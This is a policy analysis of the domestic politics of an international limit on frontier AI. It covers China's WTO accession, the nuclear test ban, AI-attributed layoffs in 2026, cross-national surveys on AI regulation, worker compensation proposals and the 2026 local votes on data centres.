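Laid-off workers could apply for Trade Adjustment Assistance because investigators could check whether imports had caused a plant to close. If a treaty limited AI, nobody could identify the workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Shareholders, by contrast, would know their losses within hours of the announcement. A limit would therefore face the same problem as NAFTA, which offered small gains to many people and large losses to a few. But the people who lost from a limit would have far more money and better lobbyists than textile workers did.

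Some of those who lose from a limit on AI could receive the kind of help tried in trade policy. Wage insurance would suit electricians, who could find other work but perhaps at lower pay. Paying AI companies for lost profits would cost much more, and voters might well resent it. The companies would probably ask for a change to the agreement itself, as the sugar growers got. Exempting certain kinds of training would cost the Treasury nothing, but each exemption would weaken the limit.

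If there is no limit on AI and it replaces many workers, the trade record suggests that voters will remain angry for a long time. Trump was still winning applause by attacking NAFTA 22 years after it took effect. Such anger could help a president who wanted to restrain AI companies at home, but not necessarily one who wanted an agreement with China. Autor and colleagues cite two studies in which members of Congress from the districts that Chinese imports hit hardest were more likely to vote for measures rebuking China.

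## China's entry into the World Trade Organization

China took fifteen years to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets trade rules for its members and settles their disputes. According to ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections, China began negotiating with the WTO's predecessor in July 1986 and became a member on 11 December 2001. The rules are binding, and a member that breaks them can face retaliatory tariffs. To accept them, China's leaders had to overrule ministries and state firms that the Communist Party had built up. They faced this resistance even though Chinese workers cannot vote a government out or form independent unions, which should make a trade agreement that eliminates jobs easier to approve in Beijing than in Washington.

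### Why the leaders wanted to join

The Communist Party's performance legitimacy depends on economic results, which were worsening in the late 1990s. Economic growth fell every year from 13.4 per cent in 1993 to 7.1 per cent in 1999. The Asian financial crisis cut export growth from 21.1 per cent in 1997 to 0.3 per cent in 1998. Feng reports these figures in *The Politics of China's Accession to the World Trade Organization*, which draws on interviews with Chinese officials. Government researchers forecast that WTO membership would add about 1.5 percentage points to growth by 2005.

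The leaders also wanted help reforming state firms. In 1996 these firms' losses exceeded their profits for the first time, and state banks had to make about 70 per cent of their loans to them. Zhu Rongji, who became premier in March 1998, at first cared more about reforming the firms than about the WTO, and thought foreign competition would be too much to bear at the same time. But managers and officials resisted, and Zhu came to see that he could blame WTO rules for changes he wanted anyway. Helmut Schmidt had used foreign pressure in much the same way at the Bonn summit of 1978.

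Jiang Zemin, the president and head of the party, also wanted membership because it would show that other great powers accepted China as an equal, and because Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, was close to qualifying and might have joined first.

### Who stood to lose

Before 1998, industrial ministries directly ran many of the large state firms, whose managers often held government posts. The ministries also handed out import licences and quotas, which covered more than 1,000 goods and gave officials a source of income. WTO membership would end most of this. Makers of clothes, shoes and toys would gain from easier exports, but local governments supervised most of them. Feng notes that heavy industry, which expected to lose, was far better represented in the central government.

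Farmers had hardly any representation. The same government researchers who predicted faster growth expected membership to raise urban incomes by 4.6 per cent and lower rural ones by 2.1 per cent. Chinese wheat and maize cost more than foreign grain and were often of worse quality. Feng also cites an estimate that 13 to 15 million crop growers would lose their work between 2000 and 2010. Fewsmith, in *The Political and Social Implications of China's Accession to the WTO*, thought critics exaggerated the damage, because farmers would also pay less for fertiliser and could export more meat and fruit.

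Some intellectuals also opposed membership. Left-wing scholars said it would widen inequality, and nationalists compared membership to the treaties that Western powers had forced on China in the nineteenth century.

### How the ministries held up the talks

China's central government had more than 40 ministries, commissions and agencies before 1998. Their powers overlapped, and no ministry could give orders to another of the same rank. Negotiators therefore needed the consent of every ministry that a concession would affect. A committee set up to obtain that consent had no staff of its own, and the powerful State Planning Commission stayed away from it.

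Feng gives an example from 1994. Australia and New Zealand offered to support China's entry if it agreed to import 180,000 tonnes of wool a year. China's chief negotiator, Long Yongtu, had authority to accept only 169,000 but was willing to go higher. Officials from the relevant ministry told him that any more would endanger Chinese wool producers, so China refused. But China had imported an average of 220,000 tonnes a year from 1990 to 1993, and it imported 310,000 in 1994. The ministry could block the deal because the negotiator depended on it for information. In a negotiation on frontier AI, ministries that promote the industry would probably know more than the diplomats about how many chips Chinese companies have.

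Zhu weakened the ministries in 1998, when he cut their number from 40 to 29. He complained that he had spoken to every minister and none would agree to abolish his own agency. Nine industrial ministries became bureaus under a commission that Zhu controlled, and a new party committee took over supervision of large state firms. The plan also aimed to remove 47.5 per cent of the 32,000 central government officials, who then had to worry about their own jobs. Feng found little evidence that Zhu designed the reorganisation with the WTO in mind. If he did not, the ministries lost much of their power to block accession as a by-product of another reform.

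The party also controlled what the public could read about the WTO. In February 1999 a professor wrote an article for a Beijing newspaper arguing that China should protect its telecommunications industry. An order from above kept it out of the newspaper, but a trade magazine published it two months later. The party did not block books explaining the benefits of membership.

### Zhu's offer and Clinton's refusal

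Bill Clinton wrote to Jiang three times between November 1998 and February 1999 to urge a deal. Fewsmith (*China and the WTO*, 1999) believes that an enlarged meeting of the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, approved broad concessions in late February. Ministries could give their views, but they knew that Jiang wanted China to join. Feng cites the political scientist Margaret Pearson, who wrote that opponents were overruled rather than persuaded.

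Lardy (1999), in *China's WTO Membership*, warned that each government had less room to manoeuvre than a year earlier, because unemployment and unrest were rising in China and the American trade deficit with China was widening. American politicians were also accusing China of stealing nuclear secrets. In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia without UN approval, and some Chinese officials wanted Premier Zhu Rongji to cancel his visit to the United States. He arrived on 6 April.

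Zhu offered to cut tariffs on American farm goods and to open banking, insurance and telecommunications to foreign companies. Fewsmith describes the offer as better for American business than anyone had hoped a few months before. Clinton's foreign policy advisers and his trade representative, Charlene Barshefsky, wanted to accept. His domestic advisers, including the Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, feared what Putnam calls involuntary defection. They argued that Congress would reject a deal that did not protect unions and industries competing with Chinese imports, and that a defeat would harm relations more than having no deal.

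Clinton said on the morning of 7 April that it would be wrong to walk away from a good agreement, but that evening he turned down Zhu's offer. Zhu went home with only a deal on agriculture. American companies protested, and on 13 April Clinton telephoned Zhu to promise an agreement by the end of the year.

Clinton's officials had meanwhile published a 17-page list of China's concessions online. They probably wanted to win over American companies and stop China from retreating. But the list also showed opponents in China what Zhu had offered and gave them a text to attack.

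### The backlash in Beijing

The telecommunications minister, Wu Jichuan, offered to resign, but Zhu's government refused. Six ministries and one bureau reportedly asked who had approved the concessions and why nobody had consulted them. Fewsmith heard the same complaint in interviews in June, but people he interviewed in October denied that ministries had been left out. Critics on the internet called Zhu a traitor. Jiang told an internal meeting that China had waited thirteen years and could wait another thirteen.

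On 8 May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the NATO campaign. The United States said it was an accident, but many Chinese officials did not believe this, and students demonstrated. China suspended the WTO talks for about four months.

Li Peng, Zhu's predecessor as premier, used the anger against him. Li had become chairman of the National People's Congress in 1998 but kept his rank as the second most senior member of the party leadership. Fewsmith describes this as a seemingly harmless concession to persuade a conservative to give up the premiership. The rank left Li with enough status to tell the Politburo that Zhu had ignored his colleagues and pushed through too many reforms at once. Jiang reportedly agreed with the criticism, although he had backed the April offer. Zhu offered to resign several times and lost control of the reform of state firms.

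The details of these closed meetings are uncertain because they come from anonymous interviews and unofficial reports, but public events fit the general account. Officials hardened their language towards the United States, and when an American envoy came in June to explain the bombing, Jiang left Beijing to avoid meeting him. Although China's leaders did not face an election, they had to worry about rivals who could accuse them of weakness.

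### The deal of November 1999

Clinton and Jiang agreed in September to resume the talks, and Clinton telephoned Jiang twice more in the autumn. Barshefsky then flew to Beijing. On 9 November, the night before negotiations began, Jiang put the American terms to the seven-member Standing Committee of the Politburo. Six members voted in favour and Li Peng voted against, according to Feng. The vote was a ratification in Putnam's sense, and only four members had to agree.

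The talks still nearly failed. Zhu came in person on 13 and 15 November and accepted two of the last seven American demands. On 15 November the two governments signed an agreement that let the United States use special rules against underpriced Chinese goods for fifteen years and extra measures against sudden import surges for twelve.

Fewsmith judged the agreement about as strong as the April offer, so the uproar in Beijing had won China little. But the Americans got protection against Chinese imports, which Clinton's domestic advisers had wanted. This gives some support to the Schelling conjecture, the idea that a negotiator with strong constraints at home gets better terms. However, getting those terms delayed the agreement by seven months, during which one accident almost ended the talks.

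Most of China's commitments would take effect over the five years after accession, which gave those who stood to lose from them more time. Grain imports faced low tariffs up to a quota and much higher tariffs above it. Before the final talks, the agriculture minister and a vice premier went to see Zhu, who reportedly promised not to offer the Americans any more on farming. These concessions to domestic interests required little government spending, as did the protection Clinton had given American sugar growers to pass NAFTA.

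China's WTO agreement was easier to sign than to carry out. China planned to amend about 140 trade laws and abolish 570 regulations, and Fewsmith expected local governments and protected industries to break some of the rules. Tan found in *How the WTO Changed China* that accession strengthened officials who favoured markets, while many others evaded reform. An agreement on frontier AI could face a similar problem. A few leaders in Beijing could approve a compute cap, but they would then have to get thousands of officials and managers to comply, and provinces that had invested in data centres might be slow to enforce it.

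### The layoffs from state firms

While China was negotiating, its state firms were cutting huge numbers of jobs. Official figures in Feng's table show that the unemployment rate reflected few of these losses.

| | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in state firms (millions) | 112.4 | 110.4 | 90.6 | 85.7 |
| Jobs in urban collective firms (millions) | 30.2 | 28.8 | 19.6 | 17.1 |
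| Private firms and self-employed (millions) | 23.3 | 26.7 | 32.3 | 34.7 |
| Official urban unemployment rate | 3.0% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |

State and collective firms lost about 40 million jobs in three years, while the private sector gained about 11 million. Some of the lost jobs continued under private owners because local governments were selling small firms, and workers could sometimes return at lower pay. The official unemployment rate left out most laid-off workers because they kept a formal tie to their old employer. *Economic restructuring and retirement in urban China* (Giles, 2009) cites survey estimates, which count everyone looking for work, of 11.1 per cent unemployment among registered urban residents in 2002.

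Most of these workers lost their jobs before China joined the WTO. In September 1997 Jiang told the party's Fifteenth Congress that firms should cut workers to become more efficient. Hurst writes in *Xiagang* that higher authorities then gave firms layoff quotas, which led some to dismiss workers they needed. At least 30 million people had been laid off by the end of 1998, though many in the north-east had lost their jobs years earlier without appearing in the statistics. Fewsmith thinks the government made some of the cuts to prepare for foreign competition. But the collapse of state firms' profits would have forced many of the cuts anyway, so the number of layoffs doesn't show how much joining the WTO hurt Chinese workers.

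They do show how much harm to its own supporters the party was willing to risk. China's constitution says that the working class leads the state, and state workers had expected a job, housing and a pension for life.

### How the government contained the unrest

Early pensions kept many older workers from protesting. Giles found that most early retirees received their pensions and large numbers of women over 45 left the labour force. Younger workers did worse. In a 2002 survey, only 28 per cent of people who described themselves as laid off were receiving the benefits meant for them. The government later introduced a minimum income for poor city residents that did not depend on a former employer.

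Protests by laid-off workers peaked in 1999 and then declined, according to Zhang's *Welfare Reform and the Mobilization Power of the Displaced Workers in China*. They broke out again in the north-east in spring 2002, a few months after China joined the WTO. In *The Third Wave of the Chinese Labour Movement in the Post-Mao Era*, Leung (2002) counted 50,000 oil workers protesting in Daqing and 30,000 metal and other workers in Liaoyang. The protests were about unpaid wages, pensions and severance money, and many of the workers had lost their jobs before the WTO rules took effect.

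Human Rights Watch (2002) reported that these demonstrations lasted longer than any since the 1989 democracy movement. Local officials had usually ended earlier protests by paying the demonstrators or using a little force. In Liaoyang the authorities also arrested the leaders. Even so, Human Rights Watch considered the response restrained compared with the campaigns against independent political parties and the Falun Gong religious movement. It suggested that harsh treatment of workers might have provoked a larger backlash and would have looked especially bad for a party that claimed to represent them.

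American presidents offered trade compensation partly to win votes for an agreement. China's leaders did not need workers' votes, so the amount they paid workers depended more on how dangerous the workers seemed. Farmers, who were poorer but more scattered, got less. Tying payments to perceived danger also made the government's promises to workers less reliable, because workers who stayed quiet had little way to collect what they were promised.

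### China and the nuclear test ban

China accepted a different kind of limit when it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day the treaty opened for signature. It had carried out its last test that July. China had tested 45 times and the United States more than 1,000, so the ban made it harder for China to catch up in warhead design.

Weapons scientists and parts of the military lost most from ending nuclear tests. They had influence, but they did not employ millions of people, and no province depended on the tests for its income. They also had time to finish a last series of tests during the talks. China's leaders could expect a better reputation abroad, especially in Japan, which had frozen some of its aid to China in 1995 over the tests.

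The test ban treaty has also placed fewer obligations on China than WTO membership has. It cannot take effect until certain countries ratify it, including China and the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999. China signed the treaty and stopped testing, but almost three decades later had still not ratified it. Its leaders therefore got credit for signing without having to accept the full inspection system. In the WTO, by contrast, other members could take China to a dispute panel from 2001.

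### Whether growth made accession possible

WTO accession may be a poor guide to AI agreements, because it was expected to bring growth and a limit on AI would not be. China's leaders expected the growing economy to create new jobs for people who lost their old ones and to help pay for pensions. Membership also continued a policy of opening that had made China much richer over twenty years. A compute cap would hold back an industry that many officials see as a source of future growth, and it would raise no extra revenue to compensate the people it hurt.

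Growth alone cannot explain when China joined. Its leaders had expected economic gains since 1986, but the ministries held up the talks for years. The deal came only after Zhu had reorganised the government and Jiang had taken charge of the decision. The slowdown of the late 1990s made growth more urgent at about the same time, so it is hard to say whether the slowdown or these political changes mattered more. The test ban shows that China's leaders can accept a security limit that brings no growth. But that limit hurt a small group, while a strict cap on AI would affect some of the country's largest companies, the armed forces and many local governments.

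The WTO case suggests that China's leaders could impose a cap on these groups if they wanted one badly enough. Their reason would have to be something other than exports, such as fear of a catastrophe or of losing control over society. These fears are harder to test than an export forecast, which Zhu could support by pointing to markets that Chinese factories already supplied. An opponent in the Politburo could also call the fears an excuse for giving in to the Americans.

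## Job losses from AI and public support for limits

Some Americans lost their jobs because of trade agreements, and many of them turned against the agreements. A limit on frontier AI might save jobs, so a president who wanted a limit could hope for support from people who fear that AI will replace them. But those people may ask for rules at their own workplace, or for money, rather than a limit on how AI develops.

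### How many jobs AI has cost

The national figures show little sign of mass displacement. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Yet unemployment fell from 4.1 to 4.0 per cent. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes the fall to a shrinking workforce, which lost about 178,000 people that month and 1 million over the year. *Welcome to the new zero* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the country may now need almost no new jobs each month to keep unemployment steady.

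Economists disagree about whether this is good news. Rainey quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called the report "awesomely strong" because most people who want a job already have one. But if employers were competing for scarce workers, wages should be rising quickly. Hourly pay rose 3 per cent over the year, less than the 3.7 per cent rise in prices. AI also creates some jobs, and investment in it helped factories add 13,000 in November.

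The most quoted figures on AI layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It counts the job cuts that employers announce and records their stated reasons. The totals in this table come from Blumenfeld (2026), *Challenger Report*. The AI figures come from a Chinese financial site's summary of the same data, CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

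| | November 2026 | January to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All announced job cuts | 75,321 | 692,510 |
| Cuts that employers blamed on AI | 20,992 | 142,393 |
| Share blamed on AI | 28% | 21% |

Employers attributed 160 per cent more job cuts to AI than in the same months of 2025, while total announced cuts fell by 41 per cent. More than half of that fall came from government, which had announced about 300,000 cuts by the same point in 2025. The number of cuts attributed to AI is still small compared with the more than 1.5 million people whom employers have laid off or dismissed in a typical month in recent years.

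The count of job cuts includes plans as well as actual departures. Procter & Gamble, a consumer products company based in Ohio, said in November that it would cut 20 to 30 per cent of its product-supply workforce by 2030. That month, announced cuts at consumer products companies reached 16,807, and those in Ohio rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble's plan probably explains much of November's total. It may also explain much of the rise in cuts blamed on AI, which were more than sixteen times October's.

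Employers also choose which reason to give for layoffs. Blaming AI rather than poor sales can make a company look efficient to investors, but a company that fears public anger might leave AI out. In October, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported that the labour data did not support what employers were saying. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that counts the job cuts, thinks the use of AI as a reason spread in November. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes him as saying that consumer goods makers and insurers now cite it too, "not just technology companies". Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, their highest monthly total on record.

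In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require large companies to tell the Labor Department about layoffs caused by AI. These reports would cover more companies, but the companies would still decide which layoffs counted as caused by AI.

These figures may miss the harm to people looking for their first job, because an employer can stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off. According to CFi.CN, research so far has found no mass unemployment from AI, but it has found larger effects on people early in their careers and relatively high layoff rates at large companies that have adopted AI. First-time job seekers are hard to organise politically. Workers at a clothing factory that closed after NAFTA knew one another and knew what had happened, but a graduate whose applications go unanswered may never learn whether AI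 was the reason.

### What people in seven countries prefer

The best evidence on whether such fears lead to support for limits is a survey experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

In a conjoint experiment, each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each about AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Because the features varied at random, differences in how often people chose proposals with a given feature show that feature's effect.

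The table gives these effects in percentage points. For example, respondents overall chose proposals aimed at safety 12.5 points more often than those aimed at innovation. An asterisk marks an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

| | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven countries | +12.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 |
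| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 |

These effects look smaller than the preferences behind them. In three out of seven pairs, on average, both proposals had the same purpose, so choosing between them revealed nothing about safety and innovation. If s is the percentage of people who choose safety when the two proposals differ on it, then

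effect = 4/7 × (2s − 100), so s = 50 + 7/8 × effect

Support for putting safety ahead of innovation is about 65 per cent in the United States and about 51 per cent in China. Lundgren and Tallberg write that citizens in all seven countries put safety first, but the Chinese and Indian results are too weak to back that claim.

#### Chinese and American respondents

China was the only country surveyed where people preferred national rules to international ones. The preference was strongest for AI in war, which matters for a frontier agreement because governments see the most capable models partly as military assets. But Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than those in any other country that AI needs regulating, averaging 5.59 on a seven-point scale against 5.40 in the United States. They also favoured government over technology firms by the widest margin.

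People in China may hesitate to tell an online survey that they want foreigners to help write their country's rules, so the answers may exaggerate the preference for rules written without them. A Chinese leader who wanted an international cap on AI could not cite this survey as evidence of public demand for one.

Americans clearly wanted safety but had no clear preference between national and international rules. In Putnam's terms, winning American voters' support for an international safety rule should be about as easy as for a domestic one, other things being equal. That is mildly encouraging for a president who wants an agreement, though the survey did not mention China as the partner. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that both publics are less supportive of international rules because their countries lead in AI and have more to protect.

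#### Whether fear changes the answer

People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected AI at work to affect them badly, favoured safety more strongly than others did. But seeing AI as risky made much less difference to whether they wanted national or international rules, which depended more on how they felt about international cooperation in general. More alarm about AI would therefore probably increase demand for safety rules but do little to increase support for a treaty.

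There is weaker evidence that job fears in particular matter. Occupation made no significant difference to whether people thought AI needed regulating. Lundgren and Tallberg take this to mean that people in all kinds of work share the worry about jobs, but it could equally mean that this worry has little to do with support for regulation. The safety effect was also 8.5 points smaller among people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these. The first group was less keen on putting safety first, even though many of its members do the accounting, translation and programming that AI is becoming able to do.

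Before the questions on work, respondents read that AI was replacing people in call centres and warehouses, so some who chose to protect "people's safety against AI harms" may have been thinking about job losses. The experiment also asked about using AI in workplaces, police forces and armies, which is different from capping the training of frontier models. About 39 per cent of respondents failed an attention check, though the results were slightly stronger among those who passed.

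*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of these uses, although the researchers had expected them to be opposed. One possible reason is that people who think AI is dangerous also think it would be dangerous for their country to fall behind. The finding is only a correlation. In every country, respondents gave the least support to weapons that kill without human control.

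### What American polls show

In late September 2026 AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre, asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent chose "too fast", including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, while 8 per cent chose "too slow". About eight in ten said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

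People can give these answers without weighing trade-offs. They can rate every priority on a list as important, and a question about speed doesn't mention a treaty partner or what people would give up by slowing down. Answers also depend on the options offered. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, so many who say "too fast" would presumably reject a complete halt. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment made people choose between safety and innovation, and about 65 per cent of Americans still chose safety, so support seems to hold under a mild trade-off.

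Pollsters have not tested public support for limits on AI with harder questions. They could ask first whether AI is developing too fast, then whether the United States should agree with China to cap the training of new models, and finally whether it should do so if Chinese inspectors could visit American data centres. Each step adds something that opponents would raise in a real campaign, and support would probably fall each time. The nuclear freeze also did worse on most state ballots than in national polls.

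Donald Trump's main objection to slowing AI development is that it would let China gain an advantage. The public may care about this less than he does. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll rated promoting innovation as highly important, and slightly fewer rated competing with China that way. Thirty-one per cent approved of Trump's handling of AI.

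Neither party has gained much from public concern about AI. According to Labow, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither. A voter who wants limits on AI therefore has no obvious party to vote for, and politicians in both parties can ignore the issue without losing many supporters to the other party.

### What worried workers can ask for

Ortutay and Sanders spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who imagines self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He could ask for a limit on the development of more capable AI, a rule that every truck must have a driver, or money if he loses his job. These demands would affect him and the AI companies very differently.

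| Demand | Effect on jobs | Effect on the danger from future models |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on development | Prevents some later losses but leaves existing systems in use | Reduces it, if the limit holds |
| Limit on use at work | Protects the jobs it covers | Little |
| Compensation | Replaces some lost income | None |

Unions have mostly fought for limits on how AI is used. The contract that ended the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 bars studios from requiring writers to use AI, or from using AI-written text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts won a contract in 2025 that keeps fully automated equipment out of their ports. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, backed a California bill in 2023 that would have required a trained person aboard heavy self-driving trucks. Unions bargain with their members' employers, and port operators and film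 studios do not train frontier models, so a cap on training is not something union negotiators could put in a contract.

Employers have the opposite interest, since limits on AI use stop them from cutting their wage bill. They have less reason to fight a cap on training, because an insurer that wants to process claims with AI, for example, could keep using the models it already has. The AI industry and its suppliers would lead the opposition to a training cap. They are a richer but narrower group than the employers who would resist limits on use.

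Support for these demands does not strictly follow party lines. Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, vetoed the Teamsters' truck bill after his party's legislators had passed it. Hawley, a Republican, worked with a Democrat on the layoff-reporting bill. Trump opposes slowing development, but 54 per cent of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll think AI is moving too fast.

### Amodei's plan for compensation

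The most detailed plan from inside the industry comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that AI may replace human thinking more generally and more quickly than earlier technologies did. If so, the economy could grow very fast while many people permanently lost their livelihoods.

Amodei wants the government to collect better data on displacement. He also proposes wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, training grants, and help matching workers to vacancies. If demand for labour fell permanently, he would add long-term income support, such as a universal basic income, paid for by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax. He also mentions universal capital accounts, presumably so that ordinary people would own a share of the growth. Anthropic published a policy framework on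 job displacement with the essay and promised it substantial financial backing.

Wage insurance has the best evidence behind it, from the results for older workers under Trade Adjustment Assistance. Amodei's version would pay people who have to take a lower-paid job, so officials might never need to settle the dispute over whether AI was the cause.

Amodei's other short-term measures have weaknesses. A tax incentive for keeping staff would partly reward employers who had no plans to lay anyone off. Training grants help only if there is other work to train for, which becomes less likely if AI can replace thinking in general. He accepts that such policies would be inefficient but thinks the gains from AI would cover the cost.

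Income support would need far more money. The American labour force has about 170 million people, and paying a tenth of them $1,000 a month would cost about $200 billion a year. A later Congress could also cut the payments, as earlier ones let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse.

Amodei treats job losses separately from safety. In the same essay, he proposes that independent experts test all models above a threshold of computing power, and that the government be able to block the release of dangerous ones. Officials could block a model only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, or automated research that speeds up the other three risks, so they could not block one for putting people out of work. For job losses, he proposes money and incentives.

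This division suits an AI company, which would lose more from limits on what it can sell than from taxes on its profits. There are also reasons for it unrelated to profit. A regulator who could block models to protect jobs would face lobbying from every threatened trade, and Amodei wants the power to block models kept narrow partly to prevent political favouritism.

### Whether labour and AI safety are natural allies

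People who want limits on frontier AI for safety reasons often hope that workers will join them. Both groups distrust the same companies and want government to have more power over them. In the AP-NORC poll, human control and protection for workers had almost equal support. More capable models could also replace more workers, so slowing their development ought to protect some jobs.

But under a limit on training, companies could keep using existing models, which they are still learning how to use. In a hypothetical example, existing models could already do the work of 10 in every 100 jobs in an occupation, and new models would add 5 more each year. Employers replace no more than 3 jobs a year because reorganising takes time. The table shows how many of the 100 jobs would be gone.

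| Year | Jobs lost without a cap | Jobs lost if a cap starts now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 |

The cap prevents a third of the job losses by the fifth year but none in the first three. A House member who voted for it to protect jobs would face re-election at least once before it saved any. If employers could replace 10 jobs a year instead of 3, the cap would save 5 jobs in the second year. So the alliance depends partly on how far employers lag behind what AI can do. Procter & Gamble's plan, which runs to 2030, suggests a long lag in manufacturing. CFi.CN also describes employers as still at an early stage of adopting AI.

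The electricians and builders who would lose work under a limit also have unions. Theusch and an electrician wiring a data centre have opposite interests in a cap on training, even if both worry about AI.

Compensation could also weaken public support for limits. If taxes on AI companies funded a basic income, recipients would have a stake in those companies' growth, and a treaty that slowed that growth would threaten their payments. Amodei thinks public hostility to data centres largely reflects broader economic anxiety about AI. If he is right, payments that eased this anxiety would also reduce the pressure for restrictions.

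Unions could still make a deal with safety campaigners, supporting a frontier agreement in return for wage insurance or limits on AI at work. Presidents have offered similar concessions to win support for trade agreements. Given their experience with trade aid in the 1960s, unions would have good reason to demand that Congress pass the worker protections before the Senate votes on a treaty, or put both in a single law so that neither could take effect alone.

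## The 2026 US midterm elections and the votes on data centres

Neither party had won much public trust on AI by the autumn of 2026. But in the midterm elections of 3 November, voters in ten states could decide directly on the data centres that AI companies need to house their computers.

Democrats won both houses of Congress. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reported that they had taken seven Senate seats from Republicans, giving them at least 54, and cited an Associated Press estimate of about 255 House seats, with 218 needed for a majority. They also ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where many data centres are being built, according to *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026). Donald Trump remains president, so his administration would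 negotiate any agreement with China before January 2029.

### The local votes

CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) counted 47, including nine whose wording did not mention data centres. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73 per cent of roughly 260,000 votes. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about three quarters of 430 voters rejected an extra review for large industrial projects.

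| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums and pauses, all in Maine | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size, mostly 25 megawatts | 14 | 71% |
| Rules of procedure that do not mention data centres | 5 | 51% |
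| Conditions on tax breaks, in Perry, Ohio | 1 | 87% |

Ohio held 21 of the votes. Defiance banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and Piqua banned them altogether, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). After Wilmington's city council rezoned about 546 acres for a data centre, residents collected enough signatures to force a vote. About 80 per cent voted to overturn the rezoning, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

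Most of these measures changed what a developer could lawfully build, unlike the nuclear freeze votes of 1982, though ten of the 47 were only advisory. The 47 measures covered a tiny part of the country, mostly places where people already objected strongly enough to get a measure on the ballot.

Opposition also weakens with distance. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centres across the country, while 52 per cent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 per cent opposed them in their own town. Some people who voted no in November might therefore accept a data centre in another state.

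### Electricity, water and land

In March 2025, 65 per cent of voters supported building data centres across the United States, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*. By April 2026, about 36 per cent did and 53 per cent were opposed. During that time, construction spread to places that had never had any. Levy (2026) reported in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections* that Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centres in 2026.

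Higher electricity bills were the most common worry in an OpenAI-funded survey of 1,952 registered voters. According to Lundry, 23 per cent named them, compared with 15 per cent each for harms from AI and strain on the grid, and 13 per cent for water use.

The worry about bills comes from how utilities recover their costs. In a hypothetical case, a utility with 500,000 household customers spends $200 million on lines and substations for a data centre that will use 30 per cent of the utility's electricity. If the utility spreads the cost according to use, the households pay $140 million, or $280 each over the life of the equipment. If the company cancels the data centre after the utility has finished building, the households pay the whole $200 million, or $400 each. A household can understand this risk without having any view about AI.

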